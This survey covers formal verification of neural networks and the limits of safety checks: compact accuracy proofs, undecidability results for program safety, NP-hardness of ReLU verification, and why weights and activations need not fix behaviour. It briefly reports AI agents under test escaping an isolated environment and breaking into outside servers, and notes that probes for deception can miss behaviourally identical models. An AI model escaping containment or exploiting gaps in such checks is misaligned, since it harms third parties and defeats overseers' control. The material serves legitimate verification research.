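The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The guarantee falls quickly for proofs shorter than that. A shorter proof examines fewer cases separately, and wherever it merges cases it must assume the combination that is worst for the model, even if that combination cannot occur.

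The averaging trick in the table corrects the same mistake as in $\text{relu}(x) - \text{relu}(x)$. Some short proofs need the minimum of a sum of two terms that both depend on a number $y$. Minimising each term separately is fast, but it lets $y$ take a different value in each term. The trick averages the second term over everything except $y$, and moves this average, the part that depends mainly on $y$, into the first term. This doubled the guaranteed accuracy for about the same number of operations.

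Less faithful explanations give worse bounds because the proof has to account for whatever the explanation omits. Some of the proofs replace the table of attention scores with its rank-one approximation and assume the remainder does as much harm as its size permits. The remainder may do no harm in the real model, but the proof contains no information that would rule harm out. Gross and colleagues found that models with tables closer to rank one got better guarantees from proofs of the same length. The relationship was moderate. In the group of proofs where it was clearest, closeness to rank one accounted for 41% of the variation.

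The error bounds also compound. The table is a product of several matrices, and approximating each one separately produced an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error. This made the guarantee vacuous, meaning no better than what one could claim without looking at the model. Even when small errors don't build up across a network, the team suspects that there is often no short explanation of why.

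A high guaranteed average accuracy may not be enough for safety. The 95.3% bound allows wrong answers on up to 790,000 sequences, and it doesn't rule out an error on any particular one.

### Explanations as inputs, and larger models

That work builds the explanation into the program. The verifier in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) instead takes the explanation as an input, along with the model's weights, and returns an accuracy bound. The bound must be valid for any explanation, so a false one can weaken the bound but can't make it overstate the model's accuracy.

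The verifier builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each input, it computes the correct answer's lead in score over the other answers in the idealised network, and how far the real network's scores could be from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must also give the correct answer. This is the margin argument again, applied to the gap between two networks instead of a change in the representation.

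Wu and colleagues trained 100 small networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Brute-force testing showed an average accuracy of 100%. A verifier based on an explanation from earlier research could not guarantee an accuracy above 0% for any network. With the team's own more complete explanation, the verifier guaranteed nearly 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the others, in a third of the time that brute force took.

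The verifier rejected about half of these networks, although they were as accurate as the ones it passed. Many of the rejected networks departed from the explanation, for instance by leaving out some of the terms it predicts. The failures gave information about the explanation but no evidence that the networks behaved badly. Wu and colleagues add that a vacuous bound isn't strong evidence even against an explanation, because translating the explanation into a proof may have loosened the bound unnecessarily.

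Gross and colleagues' models have no MLP layers, which are harder to check. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied such a layer in a small transformer that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 59. They found that each neuron in effect contributes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, so the layer approximates an integral. This let them use calculus to bound the layer's error without evaluating every pair of inputs, and the computation required grows only in proportion to the number of parameters.

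All of these proofs needed people to write them for a specific model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sketches how to automate this. The starting point is a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activations in many layers with one shared list of features. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the error of this description at layer $l$, $K_l$ is the layer's Lipschitz constant and $e_l$ is the new error that appears there, then

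$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + e_l$$

At each layer, the bound multiplies the error from earlier layers by $K_l$ and adds that layer's new error. With $K_l = 2$ and a new error of 0.1 per layer, the bound is 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 over the first four layers, and it passes 100 at the tenth.

The experiments used a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. The method gave a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. Much of the error comes from features that act on the same neuron at once. Training the crosscoder to let one feature dominate each neuron raised that feature's share from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of descriptive accuracy, so there is some room for improvement.

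These checks are still far from covering current language models. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) rates compact proofs highly as a test of explanations but lists scaling them to much larger models as an open problem. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) still describes this work, and related work on circuits with provable guarantees, as confined to small models. Ladner and Althoff report that conventional verifiers don't yet scale to a full language model either. GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, is about the largest language model for which anyone has computed bounds through several layers, and those bounds cover small perturbations of given inputs and depend on the sampled error term.

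Computability theory implies that any sound check for arbitrary programs must reject some safe ones. But the rejections described here have more ordinary causes, such as untracked dependencies, errors that multiply from layer to layer, and incomplete explanations. Better methods can prevent some of these rejections, as the averaging trick did.

### Networks written to a specification

Networks designed to follow a written rule are much easier to certify. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write the weights of 15 small networks from plain-language specifications, without training data. The tasks included validating card numbers, reading Roman numerals and finding shortest paths. They proved 12 of the networks correct on every input in a stated domain, and each proof took about a minute or less. The largest, with about 195,000 weights, decides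 whether a chess king is in check.

Some domains were small enough to test completely, such as the 327,680 inputs of an arithmetic unit. The card-number network has $10^{16}$ possible input strings, too many to test one by one. But its hidden units add up contributions digit by digit, and only 145 distinct states can arise during the addition, so a program checked them all in a tenth of a second.

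The proofs also deal with rounding, which Szász and colleagues had shown can make a verifier unsound. The 32-bit floating-point format represents every whole number up to $2^{24}$ exactly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if the terms entering each unit are whole multiples of a common step, and their absolute values add up to at most $2^{24}$ steps, the machine never rounds, whatever order it adds them in. The network meets these conditions because its weights are mostly small whole numbers or short binary fractions, unlike those of a trained language model. The guarantee also fails on hardware that switches to 16-bit arithmetic.

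A certified network can give wrong answers outside its domain without any sign of error. The shortest-path network is exact up to a distance of 4,096 and returns 4,096 for anything longer. The team correctly predicted that, on a path with steps of length 5, the first error would come at step 820, where the distance is 4,100.

A certificate of this kind shows that a network matches the rule the researchers supplied, so if the rule is wrong, the certificate guarantees the wrong behaviour. In the network for days of the week, the language model wrote one constant from memory as 4 instead of 5, which put every date off by one day. The team caught the error because their reference calendar was correct. If the calendar had contained the same mistake, the check would have passed the faulty network on every date from 1600 to 2399 and rejected the corrected one.

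## Whether one check can be both necessary and sufficient

Every behavioural claim has an internal property that is both necessary and sufficient for it. Let $W$ be the set of all weight settings for which the claim is true. Every safe model then has weights in $W$, and no unsafe model does. But having weights in $W$ only restates the behaviour, because the definition gives no way to tell whether a model's weights are in $W$ except by finding out whether the model behaves safely.

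A useful exact check has to take less work than examining the behaviour case by case. Such checks sometimes exist. For example, the spectral radius of a linear system determines whether it decays from all of its infinitely many starting points. But for computer programs in general, no exact check exists, no matter how much computation is available.

### One bad run and many good ones

Suppose a specification forbids a program from ever deleting a certain file. One run in which the program deletes the file proves it unsafe, but a thousand clean runs don't prove it safe, because it may still delete the file on another input or later in an unfinished run.

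In logic, a statement is $\Sigma_1$ ("sigma-one") if it has the form "some object passes this test", where the test is one that a computer can always finish. "This program is unsafe" is $\Sigma_1$. The object is an input and a number of steps, and the test is to run the program on that input for that many steps and look for a violation. A statement is $\Pi_1$ ("pi-one") if it has the form "every object passes this test", for a test of this kind. "This program is safe" is $\Pi_1$. One example is enough to prove a true $\Sigma_1$ statement, but proving a true $\Pi_1$ statement requires an argument that covers every case.

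*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) applies this distinction to a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolation, but the agents chained together vulnerabilities that no test had covered.

### The reduction from the halting problem

Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it eventually halts. Kang and Kim use this to prove that no procedure can sort all programs correctly into safe and unsafe ones. They assume that at least one unsafe program $Q$ exists, and that running some other computation before $Q$ neither causes a violation nor prevents the one that $Q$ causes.

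For any machine $M$, we can then write a program $P_M$ that first simulates $M$ and, if the simulation halts, runs $Q$. This gives

$$P_M \text{ is unsafe} \iff M \text{ halts}$$

A procedure that classified every $P_M$ correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Even a procedure that confirmed only safe programs, and ran forever on unsafe ones, could not confirm every safe program. If it could, we could run it alongside a search for violations. One of the two would always finish, so together they would determine whether each program is safe, which is impossible.

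Rice's theorem, from 1953, is more general. It shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Kang and Kim prove their result directly because an escape is an event during a run, not a property of the function computed. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) notes that Rice's theorem does not cover structural properties, such as whether a program's description has at most 100 states, and that a computer can decide them. But if such a property were both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour that the theorem covers, checking the structure would decide the behaviour, which the theorem rules out. So over all programs, any structural check must pass some program that lacks the behaviour or reject some program that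 has it.

Better testing doesn't remove this limit. Suppose a tester, perhaps an AI model trained on every known exploit, proposes inputs for a program and stops after a number of tries computed in advance. Kang and Kim prove that it will report "no violation found" for infinitely many unsafe programs. If it missed only finitely many, we could list them in a table and would then have a procedure that decides safety, which is impossible.

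It is still possible to prove that a particular program is safe. The usual method is to find an invariant, which is a property that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out a violation. If a program starts a counter at 0 and adds 2 forever, the invariant "the counter is even" proves that the counter never reaches 7. The theorem only rules out a single procedure that works for every program. Kang and Kim add that in any fixed, consistent theory strong enough for this kind of proof, some safe programs have no proof of safety.

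### What a rulebook can certify

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that decides whether to run programs written by an AI assistant. The main theorem assumes that the programs can perform any computation, with no limit on time or memory, that the safety requirement concerns only visible behaviour, and that each verdict needs finite evidence that a computer can check. The gatekeeper can already read all of the code, so better access to a program's internals would not help.

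| Requirement | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever value a secret has | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

For the secret, two outputs that agree so far may differ later, and an output that seems to be missing may be late. For the requests, an answer to one doesn't show whether the next will be answered, and a request that has no answer yet may still get one. Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can confirm every program that meets a requirement only if, for each such program, a finite record of visible events is enough to establish that it meets the requirement, whatever happens later. "Calls the audit function on input 0" is a requirement of this kind, since nothing the program does later can undo the call.

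The theorem comes with a method for building a safe program that a given rulebook does not approve. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook approves it, and performs the forbidden operation only if it finds some. A sound rulebook can't approve this program, because approval would make it unsafe. The search therefore never ends, and the program is safe but uncertified. The program is longer than the rulebook's checking code by only a fixed amount, which was under 1,000 characters for the four simple checkers Pérez-Acle tried. Adding a special rule to approve the program creates a new rulebook, and the same method produces another safe program that the new rulebook does not approve.

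A safe program can also be hard to certify even if it doesn't refer to the checker. Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true.

Programs like these seem to be rare. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions and found that 1.6% were unsafe. Running each for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one. These figures leave out programs the simulation couldn't classify, which would include any with a very late violation. Random programs are also a poor guide to programs written to defeat the checker.

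### The alignment trilemma

Agarwal claims that no procedure for verifying alignment can be sound, general and tractable at once. "General" means complete over an unbounded set of inputs, and "tractable" means running in polynomial time, where running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size.

The theorem has four conditions:

- Alignment is a non-trivial property of the function the system computes.
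- Two systems that compute the same function can differ in alignment.
- The certificate must cover the full, unbounded set of inputs.
- The verifier can evaluate the system on only finitely many inputs.

The first two conditions are the same contradictory pair that undermined the paper's first theorem, so no case can meet the trilemma's conditions as stated. The fourth condition is also a problem, because Agarwal's argument assumes the verifier uses only those evaluations, whereas a method such as interval propagation also uses the weights.

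A narrower version still holds, because Agarwal's argument against tractability doesn't depend on the faulty conditions. It is one of three arguments, each of which assumes two of the properties and rules out the third, so any one of them would be enough to show that no procedure has all three. A procedure that is both sound and general decides the claim exactly. For ReLU networks, this is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time procedure can do it unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For transformers with unlimited precision, or with unlimited room to reason in text, it is undecidable, because such transformers can carry out any computation.

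### Fixed networks and bounded inputs

A deployed language model has fixed weights, computes with limited precision and accepts prompts only up to a maximum length. If its replies are also limited in length, a computer could in principle decide whether a claim about its behaviour is true by running it on every prompt, so the undecidability theorems don't apply.

In practice, this makes little difference. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of prompts of just 10 tokens is

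$$50{,}000^{10} \approx 10^{47}$$

At a billion prompts per second, testing them all would take about $3 \times 10^{30}$ years.

Pérez-Acle proves a related result for programs with a time limit. Running a program for $T$ steps shows whether it performs the forbidden operation within that time, but no checker that is right about every program can always be much faster. If one were, a program could run the checker on itself and do the opposite of the checker's prediction before time ran out. This argument depends on the program being able to run its own checker. A single pass through a small network can't run a large checker, so the argument gives no reason to think such a network is hard to check. It is more relevant to agents that write and run code.

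An infinite set of inputs doesn't necessarily make a question undecidable either. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, proves that an algorithm can decide any claim in linear arithmetic about a relu network, even over all real-valued inputs. The proof replaces each unit $y = \text{relu}(z)$ with the statement "either $z \le 0$ and $y = 0$, or $z > 0$ and $y = z$". This turns the network into a formula in a logic that has a decision procedure.

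*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) responds to Rice's theorem by proposing AI architectures that always halt. Halting alone does not make safety decidable if the inputs are unlimited. For example, a program could take an input $n$, simulate a machine $M$ for $n$ steps, and misbehave only if $M$ halts within them. This program always halts, but it is safe on every input if and only if $M$ never halts. According to Pérez-Acle, the paper's architectures avoid this problem because their inputs have a fixed length.

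### The cost of exact verification

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied whether a relu network can produce an output that meets given linear constraints when its inputs are also limited by linear constraints. If the output constraints describe unsafe outputs, any permitted input that produces such an output is a violation. Katz and colleagues argued that deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete. A proposed violation is quick to check, but a method that always quickly found one, or showed that there was none, would also solve every other problem in the large class NP quickly.

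Their proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute

$$1 - \text{relu}\big(1 - a - b - (1 - c)\big)$$

which is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. Adding up the results for $n$ clauses gives $n$ only if they all hold. A fast exact verifier could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly by checking whether the network can output $n$.

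In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found and repaired flaws in the proof. For example, one component of the original construction is meant to keep every input close to 0 or 1, but it also allows 0.5. The repaired result is stronger because it applies even to networks with one hidden layer and one output.

Neural networks have an asymmetry similar to the one between safe and unsafe programs. Sälzer and Lange show that if a violation exists, at least one can be written down briefly, and anyone can confirm it by running the network. Safe networks probably don't all have short proofs of safety, because then NP would equal coNP (the class of problems in which a "no" answer has a short proof), which most complexity theorists doubt.

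NP-completeness describes the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to check. Each relu either passes its input through or outputs zero, so a network with 300 of them has up to $2^{300}$ combinations of these states, or about $10^{90}$. Katz and colleagues nevertheless proved several properties of networks this size, built as prototypes for a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Their program could ignore many of the relus. It found a counterexample to one property and ran out of time on another.

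### What remains possible

The theorems allow sound checks that reject some safe systems. Pérez-Acle describes the options with three sets: the programs $O$ that the gatekeeper must approve, the programs $A$ that it does approve, and the programs $P$ that comply with the requirement. The gatekeeper needs only

$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P$$

If $O$ contains only programs that load a number and return it, the gatekeeper can recognise these from their text and reject everything else. The verifier for eBPF, which lets users add small programs to an operating system's kernel, likewise admits only programs it can prove safe.

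How much this matters depends on how many useful systems the check rejects. Pérez-Acle tested a crude rule, "the forbidden operation appears nowhere", on every possible machine of a few sizes. The rule accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. Developers can reduce these rejections by designing systems to pass the check, and Kang and Kim recommend building a system so that developers have a proof of its safety before they deploy it.

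Exact checks also exist for restricted classes of systems. Sälzer and Lange prove that exact verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit. Once we fix whether each ReLU passes its input through or outputs zero, the network is linear, and standard methods solve the verification problem quickly. A network with 10 ReLUs requires solving at most 1,024 such problems, however many inputs it has.

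For other systems, we can use a sound check and a complete check together. A system that passes the sound check is safe, one that fails the complete check is unsafe, and only systems that fail the sound check but pass the complete one remain undecided. For general programs, we can search for a proof of safety and for a violation at the same time. This never gives a wrong answer, but for some safe programs neither search ends.

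The same approach can locate a threshold. Katz and colleagues tested how much the inputs to a collision-avoidance network could change without changing its advice. At one test point, they proved that no change of up to 0.025 in each input could alter the advice, and they found a change of at most 0.05 that altered it. The threshold therefore lies between 0.025 and 0.05, and testing values in between would narrow the range. Proofs for larger changes can take much longer. At another point, proving that the advice would stay the same took 6 seconds for changes of up to 0.01 and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

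## Why activations and weights do not by themselves fix behaviour

Researchers often propose an internal property as a sign of safety because models that behave well tend to have it, without proving that it is linked to behaviour. One way to test such a proposal is to look for two models that compute the same function, only one of which has the property. Whether a model behaves safely depends only on its outputs, so either both models are safe or both are unsafe. If both are safe, the property is not necessary for safety, because one of them lacks it. If both are unsafe, the property is not sufficient, because one of them has it.

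A property that differs between two such models therefore can't be both necessary and sufficient for safe behaviour, but it may still be one or the other. If both models are safe, the property could still be sufficient, and it may well be if every such pair is safe.

### A two-layer example

Suppose a network has two linear layers, $f(x) = W_2 W_1 x$, where $h(x) = W_1 x$ is the representation and $W_2$ is the readout. The input $(1, 0)$ stands for a harmful request and $(0, 1)$ for a harmless one. The two outputs are scores for refusing and complying, and the network does whichever scores higher. If both matrices are the identity, the network copies its input, so it refuses the harmful request and complies with the harmless one. The representations of the two requests are $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, apart.

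Now replace the matrices with

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 100 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Their product is still the identity, so every output stays the same. But the representations are now $(100, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, about 100 apart. This network would pass a check that required a distance of at least 50, and the original would fail it, although both are safe.

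If we instead keep $W_1$ as the identity and flip the sign of $W_2$, the representations don't change. But the harmful request now gets the scores $(-1, 0)$ and the harmless one gets $(0, -1)$, so both decisions reverse.

| Network | Distance between representations | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.41 | Refuses | Complies |
| Rescaled | 100 | Refuses | Complies |
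| Readout flipped | 1.41 | Complies | Refuses |

No property of the representation alone can distinguish the original network from the flipped one, so a probe on this layer would give the same readings for both. If both networks have a property, it isn't sufficient for safety, and if both lack it, it isn't necessary.

Some conditions on the weights are still sufficient for safe behaviour. The norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms, so if the norms of $W_1$ and $W_2$ multiply to at most 1, the network never moves two inputs further apart. The original network passes this check with $1 \times 1$, and the rescaled one fails it with $100 \times 1$, even though they compute the same function. The check can therefore reject a safe network, but the proof guarantees that it never accepts an unsafe one.

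No such proof supports the check that two inputs' representations are at least 50 apart. In a network with one hidden layer of relu units, we can bring the two representations less than 50 apart by multiplying every unit's incoming weights and bias by a small enough positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. We can also put them more than 50 apart by adding a unit whose activation differs greatly between the two inputs and whose outgoing weights are zero. Neither change alters the function the network computes. Every function these networks compute can therefore be computed by one network that passes the check and another that fails it, so passing is neither necessary nor sufficient for any behavioural claim that is true of some of the networks and false of others.

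The minimum distance $m/L$ from the theory of merged representations avoids this problem because it takes the readout into account. If we divide every activation by 100 and multiply the readout by 100 to compensate, the actual distance falls by a factor of 100 and $L$ rises by the same factor, so the required distance falls by that factor too.

### How much freedom the hidden layer has

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every way for a two-layer linear network to fit a set of training examples as well as possible. Part of the freedom comes from a simple substitution. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

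$$W_1 \to Q W_1, \qquad W_2 \to W_2 Q^{-1}$$

leaves the product $W_2 W_1$ unchanged. The rescaled network above uses $Q = \text{diag}(100, 1)$. There is more freedom when some directions in the input are irrelevant to the task or never appear in the training data. For example, $W_1$ can carry irrelevant information into the hidden layer as long as $W_2$ cancels it.

The hidden activations can therefore take almost any shape. Braun and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that had to link 16 items to their places in a hierarchy, in which a pea, for instance, is a vegetable, a plant and a living thing. They found a solution whose hidden activations form a picture of an elephant. The picture has nothing to do with the hierarchy, but this solution fits the training examples as well as any other.

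They compared representations using a similarity matrix, which lists the dot product of the hidden activations for every pair of inputs. They distinguished four types of optimal solution by what else each one minimises. "Size" here means the sum of the squared entries.

| Type of solution | What it minimises besides training error | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Very flexible |
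| Least-squares | Size of $W_2 W_1$ | Very flexible |
| Minimum representation-norm | Size of the hidden activations plus size of $W_2$ | Only one possible |
| Minimum weight-norm | Size of $W_1$ plus size of $W_2$ | Only one possible |

General linear solutions agree on the training inputs but may differ on other inputs. Least-squares solutions all have the same product $W_2 W_1$, so they produce the same output for every input, yet their similarity matrices can vary widely.

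In the last two types, the hidden activations can rotate or reflect, but the training data determine the similarity matrix. For the hierarchy task, the minimum representation-norm matrix gives higher similarity to items that are closer together in the hierarchy. The minimum weight-norm matrix mixes the hierarchy with similarities between the inputs. In the example with two requests, minimising the size of the weights would rule out the rescaled network, because its squared weights add up to more than 10,000, compared with 4 for the original.

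Braun and colleagues trained a linear decoder on a network's hidden activations, then changed the network's weights step by step while keeping its performance on the task optimal. The decoder's error rose quickly. A linear probe for deception is the same kind of decoder, so it could be accurate on one version of a model and fail on another that behaves identically.

### Robustness to noise

Trained networks often have orderly representations that reflect their task. Braun and colleagues asked what could favour these over arbitrary ones, and considered low error on new data, robustness to input noise and robustness to weight noise.

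Low error on new data doesn't favour orderly representations, since the solutions that minimise it include some with arbitrary ones. Nor does robustness to input noise. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected loss is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\|W_2 W_1\|_F^2 + \text{constant}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Only the product of the two matrices appears. This is what the same-function argument predicts, because input noise enters before the first layer and its effect depends only on the function.

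Robustness to noise in the weights does constrain the representation. With the noise suitably scaled, the expected loss over $P$ training examples is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\|W_1 X\|_F^2 + \|W_2\|_F^2 + \text{constant}\right)$$

where the columns of $X$ are the training inputs, so $W_1 X$ contains the hidden activations. The two layers now appear separately, and only minimum representation-norm solutions minimise the sum.

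The two networks that refuse the harmful request respond differently to noise in their weights. If we add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight, the typical error for the input $(1, 0)$, whose correct output has length 1, is about 0.02 in the original network and 1.41 in the rescaled one. The rescaled network's error is larger because it multiplies the noise in $W_2$ by an activation of 100.

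Robustness to weight noise concerns the outputs of many networks with slightly different weights, so it is not a claim about the behaviour of a single network. Two networks that give the same output for every input can give different outputs once their weights shift. This matters in practice when developers round a model's weights to save memory, because a specification that covers the rounded model may depend on internal facts that don't matter for the original.

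Even a unique similarity matrix doesn't identify the function. Flipping the sign of every training target changes only the readout, so the formulas for both minimum-norm types give the same similarity matrix. A network trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to do the opposite could therefore have the same similarity matrix and both be as robust as possible to weight noise. Braun and colleagues call the link between robustness and representation an inductive bias (a tendency to favour some solutions over others), not a general principle.

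They also ran simulations with nonlinear networks that classify images of handwritten digits using 1,024 hidden ReLU units. In one network, they reshaped the hidden activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants while keeping every predicted label on the training set, though not the exact outputs. They could also make the similarity matrix unrelated to the task while preserving the outputs exactly, by rescaling units, duplicating them or adding unused ones, for example. As in the linear case, these changes made the networks more sensitive to weight noise but not to input noise.

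### Symmetries in nonlinear networks

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extended this work to nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. A parameter symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the output the same for every possible input. Theiss and colleagues catalogued many such symmetries and proved that all of them affect the hidden layer through just three operations and their inverses: adding, duplicating and scaling a feature, which here means the activation of one hidden unit across a set of inputs.

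Adding one hidden unit to a network can make its representations of opposite requests look alike without changing its behaviour. Suppose a relu network represents a harmful request as $(1, 0)$ and a harmless one as $(0, 1)$. Their cosine similarity, which depends only on their directions, is 0. If we add a third hidden unit that computes $\text{relu}(10x_1 + 10x_2)$ and has outgoing weights of zero, the representations become $(1, 0, 10)$ and $(0, 1, 10)$, and their cosine similarity rises to $100/101$, or about 0.99. Because the new unit doesn't affect the output, the network still refuses one request and complies with the other. The distance between the representations, another common measure of geometry, is still 1.41.

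Theiss and colleagues showed that function and representation can vary separately in networks trained on XOR, a small task in which the network must detect whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. Training from random starting weights produced six distinct networks with two hidden units each. These networks fall into two families that both solve the task but compute different functions on other inputs. By adding units, the team built networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices. They also built networks with highly correlated matrices that compute different functions.

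The function does determine part of a network's internal structure. Each similarity matrix is the sum of an essential part, from features tied to the function, and an auxiliary part, from features whose effects on the output cancel or are zero. In ReLU networks, every version these symmetries can produce has at least one hidden unit for each essential component of the function. But the auxiliary part can be so large that it hides the essential part.

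Researchers often correlate a network's similarity matrix with a reference, such as one from brain recordings, and take a high correlation as evidence of similar computation. Theiss and colleagues prove that, for a fixed function, the range of possible correlations grows with the number of hidden units until it reaches limits that don't depend on the function. When there are few test inputs compared with the number of input dimensions, as is common with images, the correlation can come arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 for any reference. For 100 such inputs, 4,949 hidden units beyond the minimum are enough.

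The paper argues that harder tasks need not leave less freedom, even if fewer networks can solve them, because models also tend to get larger as tasks get harder. Similarities between large trained models would then need another explanation, and one candidate is a preference for small weights. Under certain conditions, which the six XOR networks meet, all networks that compute a given function with the smallest possible weights have the same similarity matrix. In that matrix, each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output.

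Theiss and colleagues don't claim to have found every network that computes a given function, and they don't cover symmetries that span several layers. Neither gap weakens the negative result, since any symmetry they missed would only add more ways to change a network without changing the function it computes. Some of the operations also apply to transformers. For example, adding units with zero outgoing weights to a multi-layer perceptron sublayer with one hidden layer changes its hidden activations but none of the model's outputs.

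### Effective rank in trained language models

Researchers built many of these counterexamples deliberately, so a proponent of a geometric check could reply that the check is meant only for models produced by ordinary training. That restriction is fair, and a counterexample would then have to be an ordinarily trained model.

Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, provide such counterexamples for a popular measure called effective rank. They applied it to the unembedding matrix, which turns the final representation into a score for each token. Effective rank measures how evenly a matrix spreads its strength over different directions. If $\sigma_k$ are the singular values (the strengths in each direction) and $p_k$ is each one's share of their sum, it is

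$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

For the identity matrix in the two-layer example, both singular values have a share of one half, and the effective rank is 2. For the rescaled readout, with singular values 1 and 0.01, the effective rank is about 1.06. So effective rank can also change greatly while the function stays the same.

Earlier research had linked low effective rank to poor performance, mainly in one family of small models, Pythia. Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 language models with 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and varied the amount of training data and settings such as batch size (how much text the model processes before each update) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Models with higher effective rank also tended to have lower loss, meaning they predicted text better (rank correlation −0.699).

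Most of this association came from the training settings. Larger batches, for example, consistently raised effective rank, but loss improved only up to a certain batch size and then got worse. Controlling for these settings weakened the correlation to −0.130, which was not statistically significant. A second analysis in the paper gives −0.261, which is still weak.

High effective rank is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance, since some low-rank models performed well and some high-rank ones performed badly. Among the 28-million-parameter models with a loss near 5, effective rank ranged from about 40% to 80% of its maximum.

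Kulkarni and colleagues also examined saturation, in which a small model gets worse towards the end of training. The smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, saturates as its effective rank drops sharply. They trained a model with almost the same design on less data and with smaller batches. Its effective rank also fell very low, but its loss didn't get worse. They conclude that low effective rank is neither necessary nor sufficient to explain saturation. Their experiment does show that low rank isn't sufficient. To show that it isn't necessary, they would need a model that saturates while its rank stays high, and neither model does.

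Effective rank was somewhat more informative when the team rounded the weights after training. Some of the smallest models had very low effective rank and performed well before rounding, but much worse after it. This fits the finding that robustness to weight noise depends on more than the function a model computes. Even then, effective rank added almost nothing to predictions based on model size and training data.

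These experiments measured how well models predict text, not how safely they behave, so geometric scores designed for safety need separate tests. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the experiments covered only the unembedding matrix and the final layer.

### Geometry with a fixed readout

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) reports a close match between geometry and behaviour in a much larger model, Meta's open Llama 3.1 8B. The team gave the model questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged the activations at layer 28 for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the model's average output probabilities. For days of the week, both curves form a loop with the days in order.

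Distances along the two curves matched closely, with correlations of 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Straight-line distances between the activations matched less well, with correlations from 0.36 for ages to 0.89 for weekdays. The curve also matched the outputs in a task where the team assigned arbitrary words to positions on a 5-by-5 grid and the model had to infer the structure from the prompt.

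The team then replaced the model's activations with points on a path between two answers. The probability moved smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday when the path followed the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours when the path was straight. On average, the straight path took the outputs about 2.8 times as far from the model's normal output curve as the curved one did.

They also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would move the outputs along their normal curve. The paths they found followed the activation curve more closely than a straight line did. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the paths scored 0.77 for weekdays and 0.47 for ages, while a straight line scored 0.42 and 0.24.

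This doesn't contradict the results of Braun and colleagues, because every intervention left Llama's later layers unchanged. In their results, the hidden representation can vary without changing the output because the readout changes with it. When the readout is fixed, each change to the activations has a definite effect on the output. A certificate can use this by fixing the readout's exact weights or bounding what the readout can do.

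Distances between Llama's activations match distances between its outputs, but a network could compute the same function without that match. In the original two-layer network, moving the representation by 1 in any direction moves the output by 1. In the rescaled network, the same change in output takes a move of 100 along the first coordinate but only 1 along the second, so distances between representations no longer match distances between outputs. Llama probably resembles the original network more than the rescaled one because of how training shaped it. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that the structure of the concepts shapes both the activations and the outputs, though they did not study where the match comes from.

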